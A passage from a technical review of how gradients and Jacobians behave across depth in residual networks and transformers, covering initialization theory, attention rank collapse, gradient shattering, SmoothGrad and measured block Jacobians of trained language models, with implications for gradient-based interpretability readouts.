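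A narrow spectrum also helps training, up to a point. Ling and colleagues trained 100-layer residual networks of width 400 on CIFAR-10. Scaling the weight variance by 1/L made a large difference, and the networks with the narrowest initial spectrum, c = 0.01, learned fastest but did not always generalize best. In a convolutional network with two layers in each branch, a somewhat wider spectrum trained faster than a nearly perfect one, possibly because very small weights make gradients vanish inside the branches. People who train networks therefore have reasons to accept more distortion than is ideal for a readout.

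### Growth slower than exponential

The formula (1 + s²)^L assumes that s² is the same in every block. But s² can vary, because each update increases the norm of the residual stream, which can change how strongly the next branch responds.

*Mean Field Residual Networks* (Yang and Schoenholz, 2017) analyzes residual networks whose weight variances do not depend on depth. With tanh, the squared gradient grows exponentially in √L instead of L. As the norm of the residual stream grows, more units sit on the flat parts of tanh, where the slope is small, so later branches contribute less. The growth is only polynomial with a ReLU raised to a power below 1, but it is still exponential in L with ordinary ReLU, because its slope is the same for all positive inputs.

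Skip connections also keep different inputs distinguishable through more layers. In plain tanh networks, the cosine between two inputs' activations converges exponentially with depth to a fixed value that doesn't depend on how similar the inputs were. In residual tanh networks, the convergence is polynomial, so it is still far from complete at ordinary depths.

How well a network trains is a poor guide to how well gradients reach its activations, because an optimizer uses the gradients with respect to the weights rather than the activation gradients that a concept readout uses. Yang and Schoenholz found that in ReLU residual networks the weight gradients have about the same size at every layer, even though the activation gradients grow exponentially towards the input.

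### Exact isometry with strong branches

Weak branches can give a well-conditioned Jacobian, but so can strong branches if their weights depend on each other. *Dynamical Isometry for Residual Networks* (Gadhikar and Burkholz, 2022) introduces RISOTTO, an initialization that makes every block of a ReLU residual network an exact isometry at any width and depth.

RISOTTO first prevents ReLU from discarding information. The network keeps the positive and negative parts of each signal in separate units, and their difference recovers the signal because x = φ(x) − φ(−x) when φ is ReLU. For a block with an ordinary skip connection, RISOTTO then sets the weights so that the residual branch computes M − I on these differences, where M is a random orthogonal matrix. The skip connection adds I, so the whole block computes M, whose singular values are all exactly 1.

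A branch of the form M − I has an s² of about 2, so the formula for independent blocks would predict a mean squared singular value of 3^32, or about 2 × 10^15, for 32 blocks, but the actual value is 1. The size of the branches alone therefore does not determine the conditioning, and the cancellation that RISOTTO builds in by hand could in principle arise through training.

Gadhikar and Burkholz compared their method, RISOTTO, with Fixup and SkipInit, which start the branches at or near zero. They used three image datasets and no batch normalization. When the skip connections had trainable weights, RISOTTO gave the highest accuracy on all three datasets. When the skip connections were fixed to the identity, as they are in transformers, Fixup did somewhat better on all three.

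### Partial Jacobians and LayerNorm

Transformers use normalization to control their branches. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, which gives the result a fixed length. Most current language models apply LayerNorm or a similar operation to the input of each branch but don't normalize the residual stream. This is called pre-norm.

Doshi, He and Gromov (2021), in *Critical Initialization of Wide and Deep Neural Networks using Partial Jacobians*, analysed this arrangement for fully connected networks. A partial Jacobian is the derivative of one layer's activations with respect to those of an earlier layer; the layer-to-output Jacobian is the case where the later layer is the last. They track the average sum of its squared entries, divided by the width, which equals the mean squared singular value when the layers have equal width. This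 quantity can be estimated from the squared length of the transposed Jacobian times a random vector, a product that takes one backward pass to compute.

Let q_l again be the mean squared entry of the stream. Because LayerNorm gives every branch an input of the same length, every branch adds an update of the same average size b:

q_(l+1) = q_l + b

The stream therefore grows steadily. LayerNorm also divides by √q_l, so a small change in a long stream has little effect on the branch, and

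s_l² = a / q_l

where a is the weight variance times the mean squared slope of the nonlinearity. After l updates q_l is about bl, so s_l² is about r/l, with r = a/b. The mean squared singular value from layer l to layer L is then the product of the factors 1 + r/k for k from l to L − 1, which is roughly

(L/l)^r

Power-law growth still counts as critical, and here it occurs regardless of the weights. Larger weights lengthen both each update and the residual stream, and the two effects cancel. For ReLU without biases, r is exactly 1, so the mean squared singular value is L/l.

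This requires a skip connection of full strength. If the block multiplies its input by μ before adding the update, signals change exponentially over a depth scale of

ξ = 1 / |log((1 − μ²)r + μ²)|

For r = 1/2, the depth scale is 1.4 layers without a skip connection, 10 layers at μ = 0.9 and infinite at μ = 1. Doshi and colleagues confirmed the pattern with 50-layer networks on a clothing-image dataset, where networks with both LayerNorm and full skip connections trained at every setting of the weights they tried. Skip connections alone were not enough, because without LayerNorm a ReLU network explodes exponentially unless its weights are close to zero.

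Substituting the shrinking s_l² into the relative variance formula gives the resolution of a readout at each depth. The table shows the results for a ReLU network of width 4,096 with 32 blocks and no biases. The LayerNorm column assumes that the vector entering the first block has the same norm as one update.

| Blocks still to come | Plain network | Residual, s² = 1 | Residual, s² = 1/32 | Residual with LayerNorm on the branch |
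|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 63 | 124 | 1,390 | 570 |
| 16 | 124 | 241 | 2,080 | 1,780 |
| 8 | 241 | 455 | 2,760 | 2,650 |
| 4 | 455 | 819 | 3,300 | 3,270 |
| 1 | 1,365 | 2,048 | 3,860 | 3,860 |

The entries are participation ratios. With LayerNorm, about four fifths of the relative variance comes from the first 16 blocks, where the residual stream still has a small norm and each update changes it a lot. A readout halfway up the network can use 44 percent of all directions, compared with 14 percent at the bottom.

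The original transformer applied LayerNorm after the addition, which rescaled the stream itself. The stream therefore does not grow, and later updates are as large relative to it as early ones. Rescaling keeps the mean squared singular value near 1 but does not change the relative variance. If the updates are as long as the stream, the column for s² = 1 gives the resolution.

### Attention and the mixing of tokens

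The results so far describe a single vector passing through the network, such as the residual stream at one token position, but attention connects the positions. If the T vectors of a text are the rows of a matrix X, an attention step adds A X W_V to X. The weight matrix W_V acts on each vector separately. A is a T × T matrix whose row t holds the weights that position t uses to average over all positions, so each row sums to 1.

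In an untrained model, the query and key weights that determine the attention matrix A are small, so every entry of A is close to 1/T. Every position then receives nearly the same update, and the tokens grow more alike. In the extreme case, called rank collapse, all positions hold the same vector. Dong and colleagues proved in 2021 that attention without skip connections approaches rank collapse extremely fast as depth increases.

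Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, calculated how far skip connections help. They assumed uniform attention and linear feedforward layers, and multiplied each branch by a strength α. In each attention step, the squared length of the average token grows by a factor of 1 + α², while the differences between tokens pass through unchanged. The feedforward step enlarges both equally. If T tokens of equal length start out perpendicular, their average cosine after L blocks is

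(G − 1) / (T + G − 1), with G = (1 + α²)^L

For 1,000 tokens and α = 1, this is 0.51 after 10 blocks and 0.999 after 20. With α² = 1/32, it is still below 0.002 after 32 blocks. So the 1/L scaling that controls the Jacobian at one position also keeps tokens distinct. In simulations without that scaling, pre-norm slowed the collapse but did not stop it.

The simplified model is linear, so these growth factors also describe its Jacobian. The squared length of a change shared by all positions grows (1 + α²)^L times as much as that of a change that differs between positions. Rank collapse is in this sense a conditioning problem across positions, so a measurement at a single position would miss it.

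*Mind the Gap* (Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner, 2024) replaces the strong assumption of uniform attention with random softmax attention and perpendicular input tokens. Because the rows of the attention matrix A sum to 1, one eigenvalue is always 1, and its eigenvector has the same value at every position. As the number of tokens T grows, the largest singular value approaches 1 and the second largest shrinks as 2σ/√T, where σ depends on the scale of the query and key weights. With σ = 1 and 10,000 tokens, the second is 0.02. This spectral gap makes one pattern dominate after a single layer, and more so in longer contexts. Subtracting 1/T from every entry of A removes the gap, which slowed the collapse with depth in tests on untrained transformers.

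Tokens can still differ when one pattern dominates, because thousands of weak patterns can add up. In this model with σ = 1, the attention outputs at two positions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.5, even for very long texts.

Giorlandino and Goldt (2025) study the effect of larger query and key weights in *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them*. They noticed that a row of random attention weights has the same mathematical form as the random energy model, a well-understood model of disordered matter, and therefore has a sharp transition too. If the attention scores before the softmax have standard deviation β√(log T), the transition occurs at β = √2 for perpendicular tokens of standard length.

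- Below the critical value, attention spreads over all tokens and causes rank collapse. Sufficiently strong skip connections prevent it at any given depth.
- Above the critical value, each position attends to a handful of tokens that the random weights happen to pick. This is entropy collapse, and skip connections do not cure it. At twice the critical value, the effective number of tokens that a position attends to is about two, however long the text.

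For a text of 1,024 tokens, the critical standard deviation of the attention scores is about 3.7. Common initializations give a standard deviation of about 1 or less, so untrained transformers normally start on the rank-collapse side and depend on their skip connections. Giorlandino and Goldt trained 60-layer BERT-type models, in which every token can attend to every other, and models that started in either failure regime did not learn. In language models that generate text, each token attends only to earlier ones, so the theory applies only to tokens late in a long text. Collapse appears there first.

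Rank collapse, the spectral gap and entropy collapse are all properties of A, so they determine how well a readout can tell positions apart. Under uniform attention, attention carries only 1/T of a change at one position back to that position, so the conditioning at a single position depends almost entirely on the skip connection, the feedforward branch and the normalization.

### Assumptions and predictions

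The predictions below rest on three assumptions, all of which training can violate.

The formula 1 + s² assumes random weights and branches with mean zero, which are as likely to shrink a vector in a given direction as to stretch it. If every branch instead adds 10 percent along the same direction, a vector in that direction becomes 21 times as long after 32 blocks. Random branches of the same strength, s² = 0.01, lengthen a vector by only 17 percent over the same depth.

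**Large width.** The formulas are exact only for infinitely wide layers. Real models are much wider than they are deep, so this assumption is probably the least troublesome of the three.

The calculations assume that the blocks are independent of one another and, as for plain networks, that the backward weights are independent of the forward ones. Yang and Schoenholz report that the second assumption works very well in untrained networks, but Ling and colleagues expect it to break down at some point during training. RISOTTO shows how far off the results can be when weights depend on each other.

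For a pre-norm transformer that met these assumptions, the theory predicts the following about gradient-based readouts:

1. Conditioning improves steadily as fewer blocks remain, so late layers should read best. Every further block adds a positive amount to the relative variance, and no later block can undo it. The prediction covers only how well the Jacobian keeps directions apart, since the theory has nothing to say about which concepts a layer contains.
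2. The relative variance falls fastest in the early layers, and most of it should be gone by the middle of the network. The number of effective directions keeps rising all the way to the output, however. In the LayerNorm example it rises more over the last quarter of the blocks than over any other quarter, so the last layers still add resolution.
3. Gradients are larger at early layers, with a squared size that falls roughly as 1/l. Raw scores from different layers are therefore not comparable unless the researcher first rescales them.
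4. No direction disappears entirely. A concept on a weak axis should get a low score at an early layer, but a large enough change along that axis should still move the output.
5. The total branch strength c matters far more than the choice of activation function, as long as the individual branches are weak. Two models with the same width and the same c after a given layer should give readouts of similar resolution there.
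6. Readouts that include effects on other positions should respond more to what the tokens of a text have in common than to what sets one token apart. The bias should be strongest at early layers, which have the most attention steps ahead of them.

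## How far do gradients taken at different inputs agree?

The singular values of a Jacobian describe the network at one input. Even if they all lie close to 1, the gradient explains little when a slightly different input has an unrelated Jacobian. Take the function

f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x)

From a distance, the graph of f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) looks like a straight line with slope 1, but its actual slope, 1 + 10 cos(1000x), swings between 11 and −9. The slope is 11 at x = 0 and −8.9 at x = 0.003. Both values are correct, but each holds only over about a thousandth of a unit, so neither predicts how much f changes when x changes by 0.1.

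The gradient of a ReLU network can change abruptly from one input to another because the network is piecewise linear. The gradient stays constant while the same units are on, and it jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. These jumps are more frequent in deeper networks. The resulting loss of correlation between gradients at different inputs is called gradient shattering.

### From Brownian motion to white noise

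In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied the effect in random networks with a single number as input, a single number as output, and 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer. They computed the derivative of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. If all units were linear, the derivative would be the same at every input.

With one hidden layer, the derivative at x is a sum of random weights, one for each unit that is on. As x increases, units switch on one after another and each adds its weight, so the derivative follows a random walk, which becomes Brownian motion in a very wide layer. Neighbouring inputs have similar derivatives because few units switch on between them.

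With 24 layers, the plot looks like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next. Plots for 50-layer residual networks fall between white noise and Brownian motion, and scaling down the residual branches brings them close to Brownian motion again. Vanishing or exploding gradients don't explain these results, since the plain networks in the theory are critical, with weight variance 2/N.

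### Counting the paths that two inputs share

The proof uses the gradient's sum over paths, in which ReLU removes every path that has a unit switched off. The products of weights along two different paths are uncorrelated because the weights are independent and have mean zero. Averaging the product of the gradients at two inputs over the random weights therefore leaves only the co-active paths, those that are on for both inputs.

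A plain network with L layers of N units has N^L paths from a given unit to the output. Suppose each input turns on half the units in every layer and any two inputs have a quarter in common. Then (N/2)^L paths are active for one input and (N/4)^L for both. The product along one path has variance (2/N)^L. The gradient therefore has variance 1, and the correlation between two inputs is

r = 2^(−L)

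Skip connections help because they are on for every input. With branches of full strength and no normalization, each block contributes 1 + 1 to the variance and 1 + 1/2 to the covariance. Over L blocks the correlation is

r = (3/4)^L

which is about 0.001 for 24 blocks.

The same counting works for branches of any strength s², with each block multiplying the correlation by (1 + s²/2)/(1 + s²). If the branches are weak, the correlation after all the blocks is about exp(−c/2), where c is the sum of s² over the blocks. Scaling s² as 1/L gives c = 1 and a correlation of about 0.61 at any depth. Balduzzi and colleagues reach the same limit for a network whose squared skip and branch weights add up to 1.

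As c increases, agreement between gradients at different inputs falls much faster than resolution does. At c = 10 and width 4,096, the Jacobian at one input has a participation ratio of 195, but the correlation between gradients at two inputs is only 0.007. A readout can therefore distinguish concepts at every input even though the directions it uses change almost completely from one input to the next.

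Normalization slows the decay. Batch normalization rescales each unit to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across a batch of inputs. On the branches of a residual network it acts like LayerNorm, making each further block matter less. If the network also multiplies every branch by a constant β, the variance of the gradient is 1 + β²(L − 1) and the covariance is close to the square root of that, so

r ≈ 1/√(1 + β²(L − 1))

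At large depth this becomes 1/(β√L), the form in the theorem. For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.7 at β = 0.1 and 0.1 at β = 1. The large-depth form gives 1 at β = 0.1, so it isn't accurate there.

For a readout in the middle of such a network, only the blocks after it affect how well gradients agree. At β = 1, the correlation from layer l to the output is about √(l/L), which is 0.5 a quarter of the way through the network and 0.71 halfway. Late layers should therefore have better gradient agreement as well as better conditioning.

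These results depend heavily on the assumption that two inputs share a quarter of the units. Balduzzi and colleagues found that it holds on average with batch normalization. In networks without it, the shared fraction rises with depth, and by layer 50 most units are either always on or always off. Gradients then agree better than the predicted 2^(−L), but only because the layers have become nearly linear. LayerNorm rescales each vector separately and doesn't force units to switch between inputs, so the theorem may overstate shattering in transformers.

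The figure for unrelated inputs is also a quarter. With random weights, two activations at an angle θ share a fraction 1 − θ/180° of their active units, which is 94 percent per layer at 10°. If the angle stayed at 10° throughout, 24 plain layers would still reduce the correlation between their gradients to 0.25.

### What averaging recovers

If single gradients are unreliable, one can average many of them. Take K gradients g_1, …, g_K, each with an expected squared length of 1, and let r be the expected dot product of any two. The squared length of their mean contains K terms of size 1 and K(K − 1) terms of size r, all divided by K²:

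E‖(1/K) Σ g_k‖² = r + (1 − r)/K

The first term is the part that all inputs share, which averaging does not change. The second is the part specific to each input, which shrinks as K grows. The two terms are equal at K = (1 − r)/r, which is about 1,000 independent inputs for the 24 unscaled residual blocks. At that point, half of the average's squared length is still noise.

| Random ReLU network | r after 24 layers | r after 100 layers | Gradients until shared part equals noise, 24 layers |
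|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 17 million |
| Residual, unscaled | 0.001 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 1,000 |
| Residual, batch normalization, β = 1 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 3 |
| Residual, batch normalization, β = 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 1 |

The formula also gives the stability of an average. Two averages over separate samples of K inputs each have an expected dot product of r, so their cosine is about r/(r + (1 − r)/K). With r = 0.001 and K = 1,000, the cosine is about 0.5. A cosine of 0.9 requires about 9,000 inputs per sample.

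The average gradient can be stable and still point in a very different direction from the gradient at any particular input. Even with unlimited data, the cosine between the two is only √r, or 0.03 in this example. The average describes a weak tendency common to all inputs and gives almost no information about what the network does at one of them.

Real samples usually reduce noise less than the same number of independent, equally large samples would. Tokens from one prompt share a context, so their gradients are not independent. The gradients also differ in size. Yan and colleagues found that a small fraction of position pairs accounts for most of the squared size of a language model's Jacobians, and that this concentration increases with depth. In the extreme case where a tenth of the samples are equally large and the rest are zero, 1,000 samples reduce noise only as much as 100 equally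 large ones would.

Balduzzi and colleagues observed that gradients lose signal when averaged over real images, in convolutional networks with up to 50 layers. They measured the ratio of the mean gradient's size to the spread of gradients within batches from CIFAR-10. The ratio fell with depth, and much faster in networks without skip connections.

### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad applies averaging to a single input. Smilkov and colleagues proposed it to clean up saliency maps, which colour each pixel of an image by its gradient and often look like scattered dots. The method adds random noise to the image, computes the gradient, repeats this many times and takes the mean:

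SmoothGrad(x) = (1/K) Σ ∇f(x + ε_k)

Each ε_k comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

Adding too little noise leaves the maps speckled, and adding too much makes them irrelevant to the image. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2020) attributes the lower limit on noise to shattered gradients. The noisy copies must be far enough apart to fall into many different linear regions of the network. Otherwise their gradients all contain the same speckle, so r in the averaging formula is close to 1 and averaging removes almost none of it. The copies must also stay close enough to x for a linear approximation around x to make sense.

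For the function at the start of this section, SmoothGrad with unlimited samples gives the slope

1 + 10 cos(1000x) exp(−(1000σ)²/2)

At x = 0, the average slope under input noise with σ = 0.0001 is 10.95, so the noise barely changes the slope. With σ = 0.01 the average is 1.00, the slope of the overall trend. Widely spaced slopes of this function have r = 1/51, so 50 of them must be averaged for the trend to equal the noise left in the average.

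SmoothGrad computes the gradient of a blurred version of the network, whose output at each input is an average over noisy copies of that input. This gradient may well be the better explanation if the question concerns changes as large as the blur. But the user sets that size by choosing the noise level σ, much as Sarpong and Commey note that users of other perturbation methods have to decide which neighbourhood counts as local. Averaging also discards the network's specific response to the original input x, which is real even if it holds only over a tiny range. It doesn't fix poor conditioning either, because a direction that later layers shrink at every noisy copy stays small in the mean gradient.

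A smoother attribution map isn't always more faithful. Goh and colleagues tested integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a line from a baseline image to the input, on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Averaging the maps over five random baselines rather than one lowered a measure of roughness from 1.62 to 1.52 in one classifier and from 1.54 to 1.43 in another. To test faithfulness, they overwrote the regions that each map marked as most important and recorded how the classifier's score fell. The results, where lower is better, barely changed, from 21.51 to 21.54 in the first classifier and from 21.05 to 20.99 in the second.

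### Trained networks

The theorems hold only at initialization. Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training but left its effect on training an open problem. They did show that shattering at initialization matters. They paired ReLU units as RISOTTO does, so that the network starts out linear and its gradient is the same at every input. With 198 layers and no skip connections, these networks trained about as well as residual ones, while ordinary ReLU networks of that depth did worse than a linear classifier.

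Training can change the agreement in two opposing ways. One is that a block's Jacobian may become more similar across inputs. *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng and colleagues, 2024) tested this in more than 30 language models by computing each block's Jacobian without the skip connection and comparing its top singular directions at different tokens. These directions line up across tokens in trained models but generally not in untrained ones. In two Pythia models, the related alignment between blocks at different depths started low and rose throughout training.

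Even a moderate increase in agreement within each block would compound across blocks. Let q be the correlation between a branch's Jacobians at two inputs, which is 1/2 in the random ReLU network. For weak, independent branches, r is then about exp(−(1 − q)c). At c = 10, raising q from 0.5 to 0.8 raises r from 0.007 to 0.14. The measurements by Aubry and colleagues don't give q, because they cover only the top singular directions, not the whole Jacobian.

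Training also strengthens the branches. In the untrained OLMo model that Fernando and Guitchounts used as a control, the block Jacobians after the first layer are almost symmetric, with eigenvalues close to 1. These blocks are nearly the identity, so gradients at different inputs should agree well before training. Training makes the early and middle blocks less like the identity. In the middle layers, a measure of symmetry that equals 1 for a symmetric matrix falls from 0.95 to 0.65. Shattering could therefore increase during training in transformers, contrary to what Balduzzi and colleagues expected.

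Ostrow and colleagues come closest to measuring agreement directly, in four trained language models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. They computed how a small push along a direction v in the middle of the network affects the last block, averaged over the next 128 tokens. They define context coherence as the length of the average effect across contexts divided by the average length of the effects. If all effects have equal length, the square of context coherence is the quantity r + (1 − r)/K for that direction. With the 80 contexts in each run, unrelated effects would still score about 0.11.

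The 50 leading input directions of the averaged Jacobian were more coherent than random directions in all four models, and coherence declined from the first direction to the last. A single r for a trained model would therefore hide large differences between directions. We would expect the leading directions to have some advantage, because a direction leads the average only if its effects don't cancel. But the researchers fitted the average on Wikipedia articles and tested it on news, dialogues, poems, contracts and recipes, so the agreement extends to other kinds of text.

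*How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) applies the quantity in the averaging formula to whole Jacobians, dividing the squared size of their mean by their mean squared size. The paper reports only a ratio comparing this quantity for the full Jacobian with its value for the Jacobian restricted to tangent directions, along which small changes to the input move the activation. The ratio falls from 0.88 at layer 12 to 0.13 at layer 24 in Qwen-2.5 7B, and from 0.66 at layer 4 to 0.13 at layer 24 in LLaMA-3.2 3B. It declines less in OLMo-2 7B.

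Mackey and colleagues conclude that the tangent parts increasingly cancel in later layers. This could happen even if the Jacobians agreed, because the tangent directions also change from input to input. If every input had the same Jacobian but unrelated tangent directions, the ratio would equal the fraction of dimensions those directions span. At layer 24, that fraction is about 0.09 in Qwen and 0.08 in LLaMA, not far below the measured values.

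Their readouts give a more practical indication of how much gradients differ between inputs. They decoded activations once with the Jacobian of the current prompt and once with the average over many prompts, as the Jacobian lens does, and recorded how high the expected word ranked. If the gradients agreed everywhere, the two readouts would be identical. On 25 arithmetic prompts, where the expected word is an intermediate result, the current prompt's Jacobian gave median ranks of 1, 1 and 3 in Qwen, OLMo and LLaMA, and the average gave 35, 7 and 7. On a multilingual test the average did better, with 6, 9 and 3 against 53, 89 and 23 for the current prompt. Averaging therefore removes part of the gradient that improves the arithmetic readout in these trained models.

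## What do the Jacobians of trained language models look like at each depth?

Training makes a network's weights depend on one another, which violates the theory's assumption that they are independent, so the theory's predictions need checking against trained models. Fernando and Guitchounts computed exact block Jacobians for three open language models. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B each have 32 blocks and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, and Gemma 4 E4B has 42 blocks and 2,560 dimensions. OLMo's developers also published its weights from before training (step 0) and from two points during training (steps 471,000 and 1,413,814). The untrained copy has the same architecture as the trained ones, so any difference between them comes from training.

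Fernando and Guitchounts ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through each model, recorded the residual stream at the last token, and computed each block's Jacobian with that vector as the only input. With no other tokens present, the token's attention weight on itself is always 1, while in real text it is usually lower. The measured Jacobians therefore include the token's effect on itself through attention at full strength. The feedforward step also receives a somewhat different input than it would in context.

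### Condition numbers of single blocks

In Llama, the median condition number of a block follows a U shape over depth:

| Layers | Condition number |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | about 10⁶ |
| 5 to 19 | 10² to 10³ |
| 20 to 31 | 10⁵ to 10⁶ |

OLMo and Gemma show similar patterns. The highest condition numbers are only approximate, because 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven digits and a singular value a million times smaller than the largest is close to the rounding error. *Spectral Conditioning of Attention Improves Transformer Performance* (Saratchandran and Lucey, 2026) reports far higher condition numbers, but for Jacobians with respect to the attention weights, which matter for training but not directly for readouts.

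The largest singular value stays fairly stable through the middle and late layers, while the smallest collapses. The condition number alone would therefore make late blocks seem almost as bad for readouts as early ones. A block can cause this collapse by deleting a feature. If its update exactly cancels the stream's component along some direction u, the block Jacobian is I − uuᵀ. This matrix has an infinite condition number but passes on the other 4,095 directions unchanged, so only concepts that lie largely along u become hard to read from before that block.

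The harm from a high condition number therefore depends on how close the rest of the block is to the identity. Fernando and Guitchounts subtracted the identity from the block Jacobian and divided the Frobenius norm of the remainder, the branch, by that of the full Jacobian. In Llama this ratio falls from 0.963 in the early layers to 0.518 in the late ones. If the branch is uncorrelated with the identity, the squared ratio equals s²/(1 + s²), where s² is the branch's squared norm relative to the identity's. This gives an s² of about 13 in the early layers and 0.37 near the output. Under the same assumption, the skip connection accounts for 7 percent of an early block's squared norm and 73 percent of a late block's.

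Fernando and Guitchounts report that the participation ratio of a single block, which measures how many directions it effectively passes on, ranges from 9 to 1,860. A block at the low end leaves fewer directions than the 41 that remain after 50 random ReLU layers.

Late blocks preserve directions partly because they change their input little. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) confirmed that in untrained pre-norm networks, deeper blocks lose less rank, as the theory predicts. It also cites work finding that in trained pre-norm language models, the Jacobians of deep blocks approach the identity and removing any one deep layer barely affects performance.

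### Non-normal matrices

A product of block Jacobians can be much worse conditioned than its factors, and this may not be visible from the eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the number by which a matrix scales a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged. A real matrix M is normal if MMᵀ = MᵀM, and symmetric matrices and rotations are examples. The singular values of a normal matrix are the absolute values of its eigenvalues. A non-normal matrix can stretch some vectors by far more than the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues.

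A simple example is a block that keeps both coordinates of its input and adds the second to the first:

B = [[1, 1], [0, 1]]

Both eigenvalues are 1, and the condition number is only 2.6. But 32 such blocks in a row give

B³² = [[1, 32], [0, 1]]

with a condition number of about 1,026. The only normal matrix whose eigenvalues are all 1 is the identity, which has condition number 1 at any depth.

To quantify non-normality, Fernando and Guitchounts averaged each block's Jacobians over the 1,000 passages. They took the 64 input directions that the mean Jacobian stretches most and measured how much they overlap with the 64 output directions they map to. This self-alignment is 1 if the two sets span the same space, as they do for a symmetric matrix, and about 0.016 for unrelated sets in 4,096 dimensions.

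| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, untrained | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| OLMo, trained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Llama | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

The early blocks of Llama and Gemma send their strongest input directions to almost unrelated output directions, whereas late blocks largely preserve them. The share of a Jacobian's squared size that its eigenvalues do not account for shows the same trend, falling from 83 percent to 22 percent over Llama's depth.

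Fernando and Guitchounts call the early blocks near-pure rotators. The name is loose because a true rotation is a normal matrix with condition number 1, while these blocks have condition numbers near a million. Fernando and Guitchounts also report that about 98 percent of all eigenvalues come in complex pairs, each describing a rotation within a plane, and conclude that trained transformers route information through rotations. The percentage is weak evidence for this conclusion because a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of independent Gaussian random numbers has only about 51 real eigenvalues on average, so nearly 99 percent of its eigenvalues are complex too.

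The late blocks look symmetric because the skip connection adds the identity to their Jacobians and what they compute is small relative to the residual stream. Without the identity, self-alignment stays below about 0.20 at every depth in Llama, so the late blocks' own computation is no more symmetric than that of the other blocks.

In untrained OLMo, the first block is the exception, with a self-alignment of 0.016, which is the chance level. This fits the theory, because the residual stream starts with a small norm and the first update dominates it.

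Self-alignment also predicts which coordinates of the residual stream a block amplifies. Fernando and Guitchounts linked coordinates whose activations correlate across passages and divided the resulting graph into communities. In trained OLMo, coordinates with links to several communities affect the next layer more than coordinates with links to one, and the difference is statistically significant in 24 of 32 layers. No layer of the untrained copy shows this. In Gemma, 13 of 42 layers show the opposite effect, damping these coordinates, mostly where self-alignment is very low. The median difference in OLMo is only a quarter of a standard deviation, but it means that raw gradients favour some coordinates regardless of the concept.

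### From single blocks to their product

Fernando and Guitchounts also multiplied the block Jacobians from each layer to the top and used the entropy formula to compute the effective rank of the product. A readout depends on this product.

In Llama, the Jacobian of the last block has an effective rank of about 436, but the Jacobian through all 32 blocks has an effective rank of only 6.7. This means that about seven of the 4,096 input directions carry most of what reaches the output. The Jacobian through Gemma's 42 blocks has an effective rank of 5.9. In OLMo, the effective rank of the product of the block Jacobians falls from about 326 before training to about 42 after it, so the architecture alone does not cause the collapse in rank.

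The two larger product figures, 436 and 326, are probably much too low. To save computation, Fernando and Guitchounts kept only the 512 largest singular values for Llama and for OLMo's products, so none of these effective ranks can exceed 512. The cap hardly affects the smaller figures, 6.7 and 42. The reported figures show OLMo's effective rank falling by a factor of eight, not the two orders of magnitude that Fernando and Guitchounts describe, though the true drop could be larger than eightfold because of the cap.

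The paper plots curves for products that start in the middle of the network but doesn't state their values. The collapse is steepest in the early layers, which suggests that a readout from the middle keeps many more than seven directions. As a rough theoretical estimate, if the last 16 blocks of Llama were independent random ReLU blocks with s² = 0.37, each would add 0.54 to the relative variance, and their product would have a participation ratio of about 430. This is probably too high, because the branches are stronger in the middle than near the output and trained blocks lose more directions than random ones. The corresponding figure for an untrained network with LayerNorm was 1,780.

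Fernando and Guitchounts connect the early collapse to blocks with a large leading eigenvalue, which would amplify a few directions relative to the rest. The correlation across Llama's layers is weak (−0.33, p = 0.06).

They also conclude that the bottleneck limits how many independent features one forward pass can carry from the input to the output. The measurement doesn't establish this, because the Jacobian products omit every path through another token position, and a feature along a weak direction can still reach the output if its activation is large.

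Other kinds of networks also develop uneven spectra. Haas and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which simple feedforward and convolutional networks often had a few large singular values after training.

### The Schur experiment

To find out whether non-normality causes the collapse, Fernando and Guitchounts changed it while keeping the eigenvalues fixed. The Schur decomposition makes this possible. It writes any square matrix as

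B = Q (Λ + N) Q*

Here Q is unitary, the complex counterpart of a rotation or reflection, and Q* is its conjugate transpose. Λ is diagonal and contains the eigenvalues of B. N has nonzero entries only above the diagonal, and B is normal exactly when N = 0. In the two-coordinate example, Q and Λ are the identity, and the only nonzero entry of N is the 1 in the upper right corner.

They multiplied N by a factor c in the mean Jacobian of every block, recombined the matrices and computed the effective rank of the full product. At c = 0 every block is normal, and at c = 1 the blocks are as trained. They also ran two controls on Llama and OLMo at c = 1, one that replaced N with random numbers of the same total squared magnitude and one that replaced each block's Q with a random unitary matrix.

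| Model | Trained, c = 1 | Normal, c = 0 | c = 2 | Random N | Random Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 7.1 | 45 | 2.5 | 216 | 16.5 |
| OLMo, trained | 55.5 | 314 | 12.4 | 349 | 305 |
| Gemma | 5.9 | 39 | 1.6 | – | – |

Removing N raises the effective rank about sixfold in all three models, and doubling N lowers it. In untrained OLMo, the factor c makes almost no difference. Applying the same procedure to the blocks without their identity part gives similar ratios, so the skip connection does not cause the effect. The trained values for Llama and OLMo differ from the earlier 6.7 and 42, but the differences are small compared with the effect.

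In the random-N control, random numbers of the same size as the trained ones leave far more directions, so the size of N alone does not cause the collapse.

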